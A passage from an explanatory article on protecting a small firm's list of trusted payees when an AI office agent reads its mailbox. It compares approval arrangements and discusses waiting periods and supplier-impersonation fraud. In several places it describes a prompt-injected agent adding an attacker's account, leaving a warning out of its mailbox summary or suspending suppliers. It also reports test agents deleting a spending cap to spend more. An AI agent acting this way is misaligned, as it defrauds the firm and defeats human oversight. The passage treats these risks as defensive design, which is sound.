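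The same standards cover lists of trusted payees. A bank must apply strong authentication when a customer creates or changes such a list through the bank, but it may skip that step for later payments to anyone on the list. Checking changes to the list is sensible because a thief who could add a payee without strong authentication could then make every later payment to that payee without it too.

Many cryptocurrency exchanges add a waiting period. A customer can restrict withdrawals to saved addresses, and the exchange holds a new address, often for a day or two, before money can go there. The delay doesn't detect anything by itself. It gives the customer time to see a notice and cancel. If the chance that somebody notices a false entry on any given day is *s*, and the days are independent, the chance that it survives a wait of *T* days is

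(1 − *s*)ᵀ.

If the daily chance of catching a false entry, *s*, is 50%, a quarter of false entries would survive two days and fewer than 1% would survive a week. If *s* is zero, the wait only postpones the theft. That could easily happen at the office agent's firm, because the notice might go to the mailbox that the agent reads and summarises, and a hijacked agent could leave it out of the summary. The notice should go to somebody's phone, preferably not that of the person who added the payee.

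A waiting period also delays payments to honest suppliers. The box maker can probably wait two days for its first payment, but that delay may not work for a courier that refuses to deliver until the firm has paid. If staff can waive the wait for urgent bills, attackers will claim that their bills are urgent.

### When the right person adds the wrong account

In a common fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier and asks a company to send future payments to a new account. Often the criminal has broken into the supplier's mailbox, so the request comes from the real address and mentions real invoices. An employee then changes the payment details in good faith. The FBI recorded 21,442 complaints of business email fraud in 2024, with reported losses of about $2.8 billion. That total includes other schemes, such as false orders from a company's own boss, so it overstates the losses from changed supplier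 accounts.

Secure editing rights don't prevent this fraud. An authorized person uses the right device, sees the account number displayed accurately and approves the change they intended, but is wrong about who owns the account. An approval channel can prove who made a change, but somebody still has to check that the entry is correct.

The firm usually checks by phoning the supplier on a number from its own records. A number given in the email can't verify it, since the sender chose that number. The firm has no records for a new supplier, so it has to take the number from a signed contract or look it up independently.

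Banks can help by comparing the name on an account with the name the payer entered. Payment providers in the euro area have had to offer this since October 2025. The comparison catches an account in an unrelated name, but not one that a criminal has opened in a name like the supplier's, and a hurried customer can ignore the warning.

### Adding the box maker

The arrangements differ most in what an attacker has to control. The delays and workloads below are rough estimates for a small firm that adds about one supplier a month.

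| Who can add the payee | What an attacker has to control | Delay for the box maker | Work | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | One email that hijacks it | Seconds | None | Any account the attacker chooses |
| A second model | One email that misleads both models | Seconds | Sorting out wrong refusals | Neither model knows who owns the account |
| The manager, with an emailed code | The agent, because it reads the mailbox | Minutes | Entering a code | Nearly the same as letting the agent edit |
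| The manager, on a trusted device | The manager's judgment, or the registration of devices | Minutes to hours | Reading one request | A convincing false bill |
| An administrator, on a separate machine | The administrator's account or judgment | Hours to a day | A request and a reply | An administrator who doesn't know the supplier |
| Two people | Both people's approvals | A day or more if one is away | Two reviews | Two people who trust the same bill |
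| An outside service, at the owner's request | Whatever the service accepts as the owner's consent | Depends on the service | Depends on the service | A weak procedure for changes or lost passwords |

A phone call adds perhaps ten minutes to any arrangement that involves a person, or two hours a year if the firm adds one supplier a month. It protects against a false bill more than strengthening the approval device any further would. The firm can skip the call only for entries that can do little damage, such as a payee with a very low cap.

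For this firm, the best choice is probably for the manager to add payees on a trusted device after calling the supplier, with a two-day wait and a notice to a second person. The second person only has to act if something looks wrong, so the boxes still arrive when that person is on holiday. A larger firm that pays bigger bills could require two approvals instead. In either case the agent can prepare the request to save typing, provided that whoever approves it compares the account number with the one the supplier gave by phone.

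### Removing entries

Removing a payee needs much less protection than adding one. Removal only shrinks the list, so the worst outcome is that an honest supplier doesn't get paid. When someone suspects that a payee's account belongs to a thief, the firm needs to block it at once, and requiring two approvals and a two-day wait would help the thief. Anyone who can approve an addition should therefore be able to remove an entry immediately, without a second approval.

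It is less obvious whether the agent should be able to suspend payees. Doing so might stop a fraud overnight, but a hijacked agent could suspend all eleven suppliers, and the attacker could then email "corrected" bank details to a manager who is now in a hurry. A firm that lets its agent suspend payees should require the same checks to restore a payee as to add one.

Whether a change counts as a removal depends on its effect, because deleting a line can permit more. The agents in the Circle tests succeeded by deleting the spending cap, which let them spend more. Deleting an entry from a denylist also permits more. In Coinbase's wallet policies, deleting the only rule for a type of operation leaves that type unrestricted. Software should compare the requests permitted before and after the change, as Progent does, and apply the quick procedure only if every request permitted afterwards was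 also permitted before. A supplier's new bank details fail that test, because the new account was not on the list before. The manager can remove the old account straight away, but should treat the new one as a new supplier's.
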